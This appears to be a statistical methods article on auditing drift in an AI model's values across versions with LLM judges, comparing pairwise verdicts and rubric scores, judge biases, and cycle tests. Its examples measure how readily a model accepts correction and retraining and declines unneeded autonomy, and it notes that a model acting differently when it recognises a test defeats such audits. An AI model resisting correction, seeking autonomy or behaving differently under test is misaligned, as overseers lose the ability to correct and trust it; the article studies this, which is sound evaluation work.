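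The reference labels favoured one reply in 3,662 of the tied pairs. When GPT-5 compared those replies directly, it nearly always chose a winner and agreed with the label 78.5% of the time. By a rough calculation that uses only the direction of each score difference, scoring would need three to four times as many pairs as direct comparison to detect the same overall preference. This more than reverses the advantage for scoring calculated from the normal curve.

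In 500 of Landesberg's pairs, one reply was deliberately bad, which made the task easier. In a stricter test, which involved choosing the best of four replies and counted the text processed, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each reply separately. The labels measured general quality, so an auditor who asks about one value, with a written description of each level, might get more or fewer ties.

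Other studies disagree about which format is better, and ties seem to explain part of the disagreement. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall, partly because many judges gave every reply the same score. When scores did vary, they could beat head-to-head verdicts. With Qwen 2.5 72B judging coherence, agreement corrected for chance was 0.35 for scores and 0.25 for verdicts. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judges of recorded speech. All the judges that compared clips side by side preferred louder ones, while separate scores often showed no preference, so a format can be more sensitive to things the auditor doesn't care about. But one judge called so many pairs ties that some of its head-to-head tests had little power.

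The studies closest to value judgments have mixed results. *MENLO* (2025) used detailed grading rubrics to judge whether replies in 47 languages read as if a native speaker had written them. Showing the judge both replies together improved its accuracy in choosing the better one by up to 18% over scoring them separately. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) measured qualities such as fear of immigration and negativity in political advertising. On its three datasets, separate scores from language models did at least as well as comparisons when the model first saw five worked examples and the researchers averaged over its possible scores. By contrast, earlier research cited in the paper found that human judges do better with comparisons on tasks like these.

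When most replies already score at the top of the rubric, the auditor can need many more prompts to detect the same drift. Suppose the drift is still 0.2 standard deviations and the rubric has only two levels, so a reply either reaches the top or doesn't. If half of V0's replies reach the top, the auditor needs about 310 prompts. If 97% do, the auditor needs about 1,000, because so few replies move from one level to the other.

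| What the judge records | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Score on a fine scale | 196 |
| Win or loss, same noise | 310 |
| Win or loss, no random judge error | about 260 |
| Graded verdict, no random judge error | about 170 |
| Two-level score, half of V0's replies at the top | about 310 |
| Two-level score, 97% of V0's replies at the top | about 1,000 |

The verdict rows rest on the assumption that the judge can still distinguish two replies that both get the top score, but a real judge may not be able to. On the oversight scale, a reply that welcomes retraining and one that accepts it grudgingly both get a 7. A head-to-head judge could pick the first as showing more acceptance. Whether that counts as drift or just a change of tone depends on what the auditor wanted to measure.

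Head-to-head verdicts can be hard to interpret when the true difference is unknown, as Yagubyan's results show. His judges often chose a winner between two replies whose average scores over 50 trials differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10. He concludes that forcing a choice exaggerates negligible differences. But the replies averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so the verdicts may have reflected real differences that didn't show in the scores because they were already near the maximum.

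### Averaging the judge's possible scores

An evaluator can get finer scores without showing the judge a second reply by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge model assigns to each. Normally the evaluator keeps only the most likely score. Suppose the judge gives V0's reply a 95% chance of a 7 and a 5% chance of a 5, and gives V1's reply 75% and 25%. Both replies would normally get a 7, but their weighted averages are 6.9 and 6.5.

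Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared averaging a judge's possible scores or verdicts with taking the most likely one, using pairs of replies for which people had already chosen a winner. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored replies from 1 to 9 without writing out its reasoning, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark. On those pairs, the averages favoured the winning reply 72% of the time.

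Averaging narrowed the gap between the two formats. On that benchmark, GPT-4o's scoring accuracy rose from 84.0% with top scores to 88.0% with averaging, while its head-to-head accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.5%. The gap therefore shrank from 5.7 percentage points to 2.5. Extending the scale from 9 levels to 99 was no substitute for averaging. GPT-4o's top scores then tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, though a smaller judge's ties fell from 35% to 24%.

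Averaging worked better when the judge gave its score without first writing out its reasoning. Writing the reasoning first tended to concentrate the judge's probability on one number, which left less variation to average. Wang and colleagues tested judges from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Averaging also requires access to the judge's probabilities. An evaluator without that access can approximate the average by asking for the score several times, which costs more.

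### Drift at known doses

All these comparisons test whether a judge agrees with labels. An auditor needs to know how large a drift a method can detect, which requires models that have drifted by different, controlled amounts. Kaplan's drift study provides them. He kept the training set at 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The table shows the change in how often Qwen3.5-9B turned down unneeded resources or autonomy, in percentage points relative to the version trained only on correct answers:

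| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |

To check for false alarms, Kaplan had each version answer every prompt twice and compared the two sets of replies. The true difference in this *null test* is zero. Across 40 versions and settings, the 95% interval excluded zero twice, the number expected by chance.

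On this measure, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. Each figure comes from 30 questions in six wordings. Answers to different wordings of the same question tended to be similar, which raised the variance of a comparison by up to three times. Kaplan estimates that detecting a drift of 5 points in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions. Because the automatic scorer contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, improving it would help much less than adding questions.

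Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for sets of fewer than 100 items, and Kaplan resampled only 30 questions. His null test gives some reassurance that the intervals were about the right width. Arawjo also warns that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees well with people. The null test can't rule this out because both of its samples come from the same version, so a constant bias cancels, whereas the judge may treat two different versions differently. Arawjo recommends having people label a small sample of at least 15 items and using those labels to correct the estimate.

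The 3-point figure with reasoning on is smaller partly because Qwen's scores were near the top of the scale, so it isn't enough to conclude that the measurement worked best there. Qwen gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, so its results varied little and a small drop was easier to detect. But a drop of a few points near the top can require a larger change in the model than the same drop near the middle. In the two-level example above, the same underlying drift lowers the share of top replies by about 11 percentage points when that share starts at 50%, but by only 2.5 points when it starts at 97%.

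Kaplan also had a second judge rate the replies from 1 to 7, in case the yes-or-no labels had missed partial changes. For the version trained on 75% harmful answers, the average fell by 1.74 points with reasoning off and by 0.02 with reasoning on. The comparison model, trained only on correct answers, had scored 7 on 97% of its replies, so the ratings could not show a change within the top level. A finer scale does not help when nearly all the replies get the same score. Kaplan recommends writing questions on which the model does not start at the top or bottom of the scale.

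It is less clear that head-to-head verdicts would have found the missing drift, because with reasoning on, most of it may not have been in the replies. Kaplan argues that a 30-point drop is far too large for a ceiling effect to have hidden, and that reasoning changed what the model answered. A judge that sees only the final replies can't detect a disposition that doesn't show in them, whether it compares replies head-to-head or scores them with a rubric.

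Neither of Kaplan's studies includes head-to-head verdicts, and in the earlier one he acknowledges that a pairwise method might differ in how well it detects differences. He kept the replies from the drift study, and researchers can request most of them, so someone could run the comparison without retraining any models. They would compare the 75% version with the one trained on correct answers, and also compare two sets of replies from the latter, where the wins should split evenly. Settling the matter would require more prompts, because even if all 180 were independent, the test would reliably detect only a win rate of about 60% or more.

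## What besides values can move each measure?

An auditor who only compares versions may not need to remove a judge's biases. Kaplan argues that when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, its biases and blind spots cancel, provided they stay the same between the two ratings. If a judge scores every reply half a point too high, both averages rise by half a point and the paired difference doesn't change. By this argument, the judge also doesn't have to be more capable than the model it rates.

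Kaplan notes that the judge can't detect a change that falls entirely within its blind spots, and that a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test defeats any behavioural measurement. An ordinary update can also lead the judge to report drift where there was none. This can happen even if the judge applies exactly the same bias to both versions, when that bias responds to something other than values that the update changed.

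Suppose the judge adds half a point to any reply that sounds confident. V0 sounds confident on 20% of prompts and V1 on 70%, but they accept correction equally. The bias raises V0's average by 0.10 and V1's by 0.35, so acceptance of correction seems to rise by 0.25 points, just above the 0.24 points the company can detect with 200 prompts. Updates often change length, tone and formatting as well as confidence, and a judge's bias toward any of these can have the same effect. Kaplan's null test can't reveal this effect because it compares a version only with itself.

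### Confident, wordy and flattering replies

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how much such features sway each method. They had a language model rewrite replies to be more assertive, more complex and wordy, or more polite and accommodating (which they call sycophantic). They told the model not to change facts or figures and not to correct errors. Four open models served as judges. In head-to-head judging, they saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. In separate scoring, they rated each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability.

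The main test used replies to MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions. The researchers recorded which of two replies the judge preferred, rewrote the other, and asked the judge again. On average, the preference flipped to the rewritten reply in about 35% of head-to-head comparisons but only 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. The three kinds of rewriting had nearly equal effects.

A second test used 400 prompts with formatting rules that software could check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. The judges had to assess only whether a reply followed the rules. When both replies followed all of them, separate scores nearly always tied, while head-to-head judges nearly always picked a winner:

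| Judge | Flips, head-to-head | Flips, scores | Ties, head-to-head | Ties, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The researchers then took replies that broke one, two or all three rules and made them more assertive. Head-to-head judges became much worse at picking the reply that followed the rules, especially when the other reply broke only one or two. When judges scored each reply separately, accuracy hardly changed. Making the replies of the three lowest-ranked MT-Bench models more assertive also raised those models' Elo ratings sharply under head-to-head judging, but much less when the ratings came from separate scores.

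Tripathi and colleagues argue that comparison amplifies small differences. If two replies meet the stated criterion equally well, they differ mainly in style, so a judge that avoids ties will choose on style. A judge that sees only one reply has no other tone to compare it with. Many of the forced choices Yagubyan recorded between near-equal replies were unstable. Random picks average out over hundreds of prompts, but a consistent preference for confident replies will still skew the result.

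The comparison between 35% and 9% probably overstates the advantage of scoring for an auditor. A judge that gave every reply a 7 would never flip, but it would never detect drift either. The formatting test partly addresses this concern because the scores did identify the replies that broke rules, but a missing paragraph is easier to spot than a grudging tone. The rewriting model may also have improved some replies, and a neutral rewrite would have shown how often that happened. Finally, a flip rate doesn't measure how far a bias moves the average. The half-point bonus for confidence in the example above moved the average by 0.25, though it would never reverse a comparison between a 5 and a 7.

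### From quality to values

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) studied a task closer to judging values. They asked 11 judges, mostly models from 2024, which of two replies was safer. In one test, they added an apology and a refusal to the start of a reply and left the rest unchanged, so the model seemed to decline and then answered anyway. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy to the original by a net 97 percentage points. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost neutral.

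When the two replies came from different models, adding the apology moved win rates by at most 15 points. Successive versions of one product may often give nearly identical replies, so the larger effect could be more relevant. Longer wording moved win rates between models by less than 2.5 points.

Surface features can also sway judgments of values. If an update taught a model to open with "I respect your decision" but still set the same conditions for accepting correction, the model could seem more accepting of correction than before. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested only head-to-head verdicts, so their results don't show whether an apology would affect rubric scores less. The evidence that rubric scores are more robust still comes from judgments of quality and formatting.

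Distractions are also harder to define when a judge is measuring values. Extra politeness is irrelevant to a paragraph count, but it may be the very drift that an auditor measuring sycophancy is trying to detect.

### The order of the replies

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the first reply, or the second, regardless of their content. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it for 21 judges as how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The bias was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. If a company used GPT-5.4 as the judge and always put the newer version in the position it disfavours, this bias would put two identical versions 58 Elo points apart, compared with the 14-point gap between V11 and V12.

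Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a repeat reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 10 points. An auditor also can't rely on a bias figure from another task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the model strongly preferred the second position when judging summaries. Of 908 pairs on which its answers depended on order, it chose whichever summary was shown second in both orders on 794, and whichever was shown first in both orders on one.

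Position bias is strongest when replies are similar. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had judges compare school texts that people had already rated. When the order was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs furthest apart in readability, but on only 66% of the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm to an overall ranking. This is less reassuring when comparing successive model versions, because most pairs may be close. Asking about a specific quality doesn't solve the problem. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared replies containing advertisements on six stated dimensions, and on average 31% of their verdicts were inconsistent after a swap.

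Always showing the newer version second makes position bias look like drift. If δ is again the advantage of coming first, the log-odds that the newer version wins are θ_new − θ_old − δ. Every link in a chain design contains the same −δ, so a biased judge and a steady decline can produce the same verdicts. A reference design in which V0 always comes first has the same flaw. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that position bias can be separated from drift if and only if the comparisons include a loop around which the order effects don't cancel. The simplest such loop is one pair shown in both orders.

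In the earlier three-version example, which forms a longer loop, V1 scored 35 points below V0, V2 scored 56 below V1, and the direct comparison put V2 42 below V0. If the judge always saw the newer version second, the 91-point drop through V1 includes δ twice and the 42-point direct drop includes it once, which puts the estimate of δ at 49 points. Correcting for it puts V1 at +14 and V2 at +7 relative to V0, so the apparent decline disappears. But with 200 prompts per pair, the 95% interval for δ runs from about −35 to 133. Swapping the order within each pair gives a much better estimate.

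Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes a false preference between equal versions, but a strong order bias still makes real differences look smaller. Suppose a judge picks the second of two equal replies 88% of the time, and V1's true lead is 87 points. V1 wins 92% of comparisons when it comes second and 18% when it comes first. The average is 55%, which implies a lead of only 37 points. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the order bias, δ, in the fit instead of averaging over both orders. With the milder bias in the company's earlier example, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

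Swapping the order of the replies also doesn't control for style, because a reply keeps its tone and length in either position. Tripathi and colleagues judged every pair in both orders and still found that judgments flipped in 35% of cases.

### Adjusting for length and style

An evaluator can add a measured feature of the replies, such as length, to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ + γ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

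Here x is the length of each reply and γ is how strongly length is associated with winning. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as estimating what the preference would be if all the models had the same style. LMArena's version, now on Arena.ai, adjusts for length, headers, lists and bold text. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), it has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

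Suppose V1's reply is longer than V0's on 140 prompts and shorter on 60, and x records only which reply is longer. V1 wins 56 of the 140 (40%) and 36 of the 60 (60%). Its 92 wins out of 200 put it 28 rating points below V0. But each version wins 40% of the time when its reply is longer and 60% when it is shorter, so the fit attributes the whole gap to length and sets the difference in strength to zero. The fit can separate length from strength only if the difference in length varies across prompts.

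Adjusting for length would give the right result if the judge disliked long replies for their length alone. But suppose V1 asks for a delay more often than V0, and asking takes an extra sentence. The longer replies then lose because they accept correction less readily. The numbers could be the same in both cases, but in the second the adjustment would remove a real change in values. Adjusting for warmth when measuring sycophancy would cause the same problem.

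Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) had the same difficulty in *What Wins a Vote?*, an analysis of about 137,000 human votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare chatbots. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks, but the data couldn't show whether this removed a bias or part of what made the answers good. Adjusting for formatting alone made the ranking agree slightly less with all seven capability benchmarks, though none of the differences was conclusive. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together, and say that separating the two explanations requires an experiment that varies presentation while the content stays fixed.

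An auditor could estimate how much false drift style produces by rewriting V0's replies in V1's style, checking that the content is unchanged, and having the judge compare the rewrites with the originals. Any preference for one over the other would be the estimate.

The auditor would have to use the same judge, because judges can have opposite preferences. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of replies with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted with markdown. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted reply 57% of the time on average, and four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. When one reply was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer one by a net 44 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one by 12. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts, but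 they used ordinary pairs, whose content also differed.

Adjusting for judge bias can make results less accurate when the judge is unbiased. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a simulation of choosing the best items with limited comparisons, in which a model with bias terms found 79% of the best items and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model found 86%.

### Biases in rubric scores

Rubric scores have their own distortions. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats a judge's leniency like an examiner's severity. Constant leniency cancels out between versions until scores reach the top of the scale. If a lenient judge gives the top score of 7 to replies that ask for a delay, the scores won't show a move from outright acceptance to such requests. Clustering of scores on a few levels can hide a slight change in values, but it can also stop a slightly more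 confident tone from changing a score.

The order in which a rubric lists its scores can also affect the results. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the five score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would have chosen each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Across their judges and datasets, reordering the descriptions changed which reply scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Keeping one order for every model version avoids a sudden jump, but a judge that favours the last position will still push scores towards 7 on a scale listed from 1 to 7. Averaging over a few random orders reduces this bias. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of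 the improvement in agreement with people that ten gave.

Style can still affect rubric scores when the criteria are vague. If a score of 7 means only "respects oversight", a judge may give it to a reply that warmly welcomes correction and then asks for a delay. Tone has less influence when the criterion describes what the model agrees to do.

Criteria can also fail to cover some replies. Kaplan's automatic scorer had to choose among fixed answer categories even when the model had misunderstood the question, for example by answering about the user's situation instead of its own. His main conclusions held when those replies were excluded, but the intervals for three borderline results then included zero, among them an apparent 5-point improvement after fine-tuning on correct advice. A category for replies that take no position would let an auditor report changes in misunderstandings separately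 from changes in values.

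## What if the verdicts do not form a consistent order?

A Bradley-Terry fit ranks the versions even when the judge's verdicts contradict one another. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* warns that forcing such verdicts into one order can distort the ranking. Contradictory verdicts can also make a model appear to drift steadily across versions even though its last version matches its first.

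### How a trade-off produces a cycle

Suppose the judge uses three criteria to decide which reply shows more acceptance of correction: how promptly the model accepts, how few conditions it sets, and how much help it offers with the retraining. Each version has a level from 1 to 3 on each criterion, and the version ahead on most of them wins.

| Version | Promptness | Few conditions | Help | Total | Result against the version before |
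|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | |
| V2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Wins on promptness and help |
| V3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Wins on promptness and conditions |
| V4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Wins on conditions and help |

Each update gains one point on two criteria and loses two points on the third. A different criterion loses each time, so after three updates V4 is identical to V1. Each version still beats the one before it if the verdict goes to the version that scores higher on most criteria, because the size of the loss doesn't affect the verdict.

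This can also happen when each prompt brings out only one criterion. Suppose each of three criteria decides a third of the prompts. Every version then beats the previous one on two thirds of the prompts, a gain of about 120 Elo points. After three updates, a chain design shows a total gain of about 360 points, even though the model behaves as it did at the start.

This judge is consistent on any single prompt. It ranks V3 first, then V2, then V1 when promptness decides, and V1 first, then V3, then V2 when conditions decide. The cycle appears only when the verdicts are added up across prompts. In 1785, Condorcet formalised the same paradox for elections, in which voters who each have a consistent ranking can produce majorities that prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Checking for contradictions prompt by prompt can therefore miss a cycle in the overall ranking of versions.

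A chain's own data can't reveal the problem, because three free strengths can always fit three results exactly. Comparing V4 directly with V1 would expose it, since the chain predicts that V4 will win on 89% of prompts but the judge would split evenly between them. A reference design avoids the false upward trend, but its order depends on the reference. With V1 as the reference, V2 shows the most acceptance and V3 the least, whereas with V2 as the reference, V3 shows the most and V1 the least.

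### How often judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such contradictions with two judges now several generations old, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges compared pairs of replies to the 805 varied instructions in AlpacaEval, seeing each pair in both orders. For selected groups of three models, the researchers counted the instructions on which the three verdicts were inconsistent. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the share was 3.98% for three models of clearly different quality and 8.45% for three of similar quality, as successive versions of one product are.

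Most of these inconsistencies were not cycles. The researchers called a comparison a tie if the judge's preference was between 47.5% and 52.5%. They counted three verdicts as inconsistent if, for example, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. When they stopped allowing ties, the rates fell to 0.25% and 2.86%, or 2 and 23 instructions out of 805. Random verdicts would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles.

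For the similar models, swapping the order of the replies changed at least one preference on 67 of the 68 inconsistent instructions. Much of the inconsistency therefore overlaps with position bias. But a judge that is less sensitive to order can still produce more cycles. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning first, swapping the replies changed its preferences less often, but the number of inconsistent instructions, counted without the tie band, rose from 23 to 47.

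A lack of cycles is poor evidence of good judgment, because a judge that always picked the longer reply would never produce a cycle. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions for every group of models with the tie band, but on less than 2% without it. Xu and colleagues suspect that other biases, such as a preference for long replies, decided its verdicts once the order effects had averaged out.

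The researchers also compared 20 whole models with one another and found no cycles, though one appeared when they kept only a single verdict per instruction, with the replies in random order. Rankings depended on which model served as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank across all 20 baselines. Chance would cause some of this reshuffling among models with similar win rates, but the researchers don't report how much. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with a human leaderboard from 95.0% to 96.4%, after adjusting for length.

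More recent judges have produced cycles too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Rates from different papers are hard to compare because their definitions differ. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but that is the share of replies that belong to any inconsistent group, including groups that are inconsistent only because of ties. A few contradictory verdicts can put many replies into one such group.

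### Noise around one order, or several orders?

Random error can produce cycles even if the judge has one underlying order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether random error is enough to explain the cycles. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C at least 70% of the time, provided each item has one score and the noise is independent. The Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's simplest case both imply this constraint on win rates.

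Seven open models chose repeatedly between pairs of items, with 50 items in each of four tasks. In one task, the model decided which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but chose the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin. For nearly every model and task, violations of the condition were larger than noise around a single order could explain. They remained significant when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed.

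A mixture of several consistent orders generally predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single order. This happens in the example above, where different prompts bring out different criteria. But the orders need not represent different values. Several models also needed more than one order when comparing US cities by population, a factual question. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its inferred orders and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like a mixture. Their results make it risky to assume that a judge has a single order, although they studied choices between fixed items, not replies from successive versions.

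### Do errors on close pairs matter?

Brocai and Becker argue that tests of consistency make judges look worse than they are. Their six judges never produced a strict cycle when comparing school texts or student essays. A pair counted as a tie if the judge changed its pick when the order was swapped. In the most common violation, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This happened in 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, depending on the judge and the texts.

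Errors on close pairs do little damage to a ranking because, in the Bradley-Terry model, reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood by the difference in strength between the two items. That change is 0.08 for versions 14 Elo points apart and 2.30 for versions 400 points apart. In a simulation where all the judges had the same 60% agreement with people and only the placement of their errors varied, the rankings became less accurate as more of the errors fell on pairs that were far apart.

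The real judges showed a similar pattern. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the two texts swapped places, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's verdicts on the easy pairs were enough to rank most of the texts.

However, an auditor who compares V12 with V11 may have no easy pairs to rely on, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more when the models perform similarly. By their standard, a judge that is right about large differences but decides close pairs by length is much better than one that is right about close pairs but wrong about large differences. They are right when the task is ranking 200 varied texts, but if an auditor used the first judge to measure a small change between two versions, it could report a change in length as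 value drift.

The pattern of two ties and a winner also has a different meaning in a series of versions. Suppose the judge can't separate V0 from V1, or V1 from V2, but can tell V0 from V2. A test of transitivity counts this as a violation, but slow drift produces the same pattern, and Brocai and Becker agree that such a result can be valid. The prompt-perturbation study proposes rewording each prompt several times and discarding the wordings whose comparisons contain too many cycles. Its count of cycles includes this pattern, so on a series of versions the filter could remove the prompts that show the drift most clearly.

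### When scores and verdicts disagree

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) studied both transitivity and conflicts between a judge's head-to-head verdicts and the scores it gave each reply separately. They counted a conflict when the lower-scoring reply won, when two replies had the same score but one won, or when two replies had different scores but tied.

One remedy changes both methods. For scores, the judge uses a 100-point scale instead of a 5-point one, and the evaluator averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. For verdicts, the evaluator adds up the judge's probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie across both orders of presentation and picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives V0 a 70% chance of winning in one order and 45% in the other, with no chance of a tie. The usual rule records a tie because the judge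 picks a different winner in each order. Adding the probabilities gives V0 1.15 and V1 0.85, so V0 wins.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-70B, before | After | GPT-4o, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between score and verdict | 23.32% | 14.89% | 27.95% | 22.60% |
| Groups of five replies with a transitivity violation | 15.22% | 4.40% | 24.33% | 6.01% |
| Verdicts that match the reference labels | 80.42% | 81.61% | 78.67% | 81.51% |

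The violation rates are higher than they would be for single triples, because five replies form ten triples and the whole group counts as a violation if any one of them is inconsistent. Consistency also improved far more than accuracy did. Most of the original violations involved ties, so a method that declares fewer ties has fewer opportunities for violations. An auditor can use the summed probabilities because they retain information that a forced tie discards, but the lower violation rate doesn't mean that the judge has become much better at detecting drift.

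Scores and verdicts may conflict for several reasons. The scale may be too coarse to separate the replies, as with the tied scores Landesberg found. The judge may also respond more strongly to style when it sees both replies. Or the two methods may weigh the criteria differently. In the trade-off example, V2 beats V1 although both total 6, and neither result is a mistake. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports widespread conflicts in newer judges too, even when each score was the average of two ratings. GPT-5-Chat was more consistent than most judges but still did poorly on the harder set of questions.

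If the newer version has a lower rubric average but wins head-to-head, the auditor shouldn't average the two results. Scoring each criterion separately would show whether the model has improved on some criteria and worsened on others. If it hasn't improved on any, a change in style becomes a more likely explanation for the win.

### Testing the loops

To find a cycle between versions, the company has to add comparisons that close a loop. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they combine trials of several treatments. If some trials compare A with B and others compare B with C, adding the two differences gives an indirect estimate for A against C, which they can check against trials that compared A with C directly. *Identifying inconsistency in network meta‐analysis* describes the standard test, which works for versions as follows:

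1. For each comparison, take the log-odds, ln(wins/losses). Its variance is about 1/wins + 1/losses.
2. Go round the loop in one direction and add the log-odds, reversing the sign of any comparison that runs the other way. If one set of strengths explains all the results, the true sum is zero.
3. Add the variances and take the square root to get the standard error of the sum.
4. Divide the sum by its standard error. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction is inconsistent at the 5% level.

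In the earlier three-version example, the 49-point gap between V2's direct and indirect results has a standard error of 43, so chance could easily explain it. In the trade-off example with 200 prompts, each update wins by about 133 to 67, or 119 points, and V4 ties with V1. The loop sums to 357 points with a standard error of 51, which is seven standard errors from zero.

The test shows that the loop is inconsistent but not which comparison is at fault. *A new approach to evaluating loop inconsistency in network meta-analysis* (Turner, Band and colleagues, 2023) describes inconsistency as a property of the loop. A fixed advantage for one position can also produce a non-zero sum, so the company should judge each pair in both orders first.

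The simple formula for the standard error assumes that the comparisons are independent, as separate medical trials are. But comparisons between versions usually reuse the same replies. If V1 gives an unusually accepting reply, it does better against both V0 and V2, and the two effects largely cancel around the loop. The formula therefore tends to overstate the error. When the versions are equal and the judge is consistent on every prompt, the true standard error is about 58% of the calculated one. The bootstrap over whole prompts gives the right figure.

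Even so, the test has little power. With 200 prompts per pair, the formula gives about 119 points as the smallest inconsistency the test can detect in a loop of three versions, or 69 in the most favourable case. Longer loops are noisier because they contain more comparisons. If the company adds a direct comparison between V12 and V0 to its chain, the loop has 13 comparisons, and the minimum rises to about 248 points, or 143 at best. A loop that passes the test may still contain an inconsistency several times larger than the 14-point change between V11 and V12.

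Short loops, which compare each version with the one two places back, take 11 extra comparisons for V0 to V12 and help locate a problem. The long loop, which compares V12 directly with V0, checks the total drift that the company wants to report. Testing 11 short loops at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm in every two such series, so a single marginal failure is weak evidence of a real inconsistency.

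Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) recommend a simpler measure in *Can LLMs Rank?*, the *coefficient of consistency*. It equals 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. A triple can be checked for a cycle only if the judge has compared all three of its pairs, which never happens in a chain or with a single reference version. V0 to V12 form 286 triples, and comparing a random 40% of the 78 pairs would cover all three pairs in about 18 of them.

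The coefficient is hard to interpret for versions that barely differ, because it counts wins and ignores their margins. If all 13 versions had the same values, the winners would be random. The coefficient would then average about 0.7 even for a judge that was consistent on every prompt, and about 0.2 if every verdict were an independent coin flip. A low coefficient might therefore mean only that the model hasn't drifted. A high coefficient doesn't guarantee a repeatable ranking. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models set priorities for housing and emergency care. Llama's verdicts contained the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next.

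If the verdicts clearly form a loop, the company should publish the separate comparisons instead of one strength score per version. It can also ask the judge about each criterion separately. In the trade-off example, the verdicts on promptness alone put V3 first, V2 second, and V1 and V4 tied, with no loop. This works as long as no criterion combines qualities that can move in opposite directions.

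### Why average scores never form a cycle

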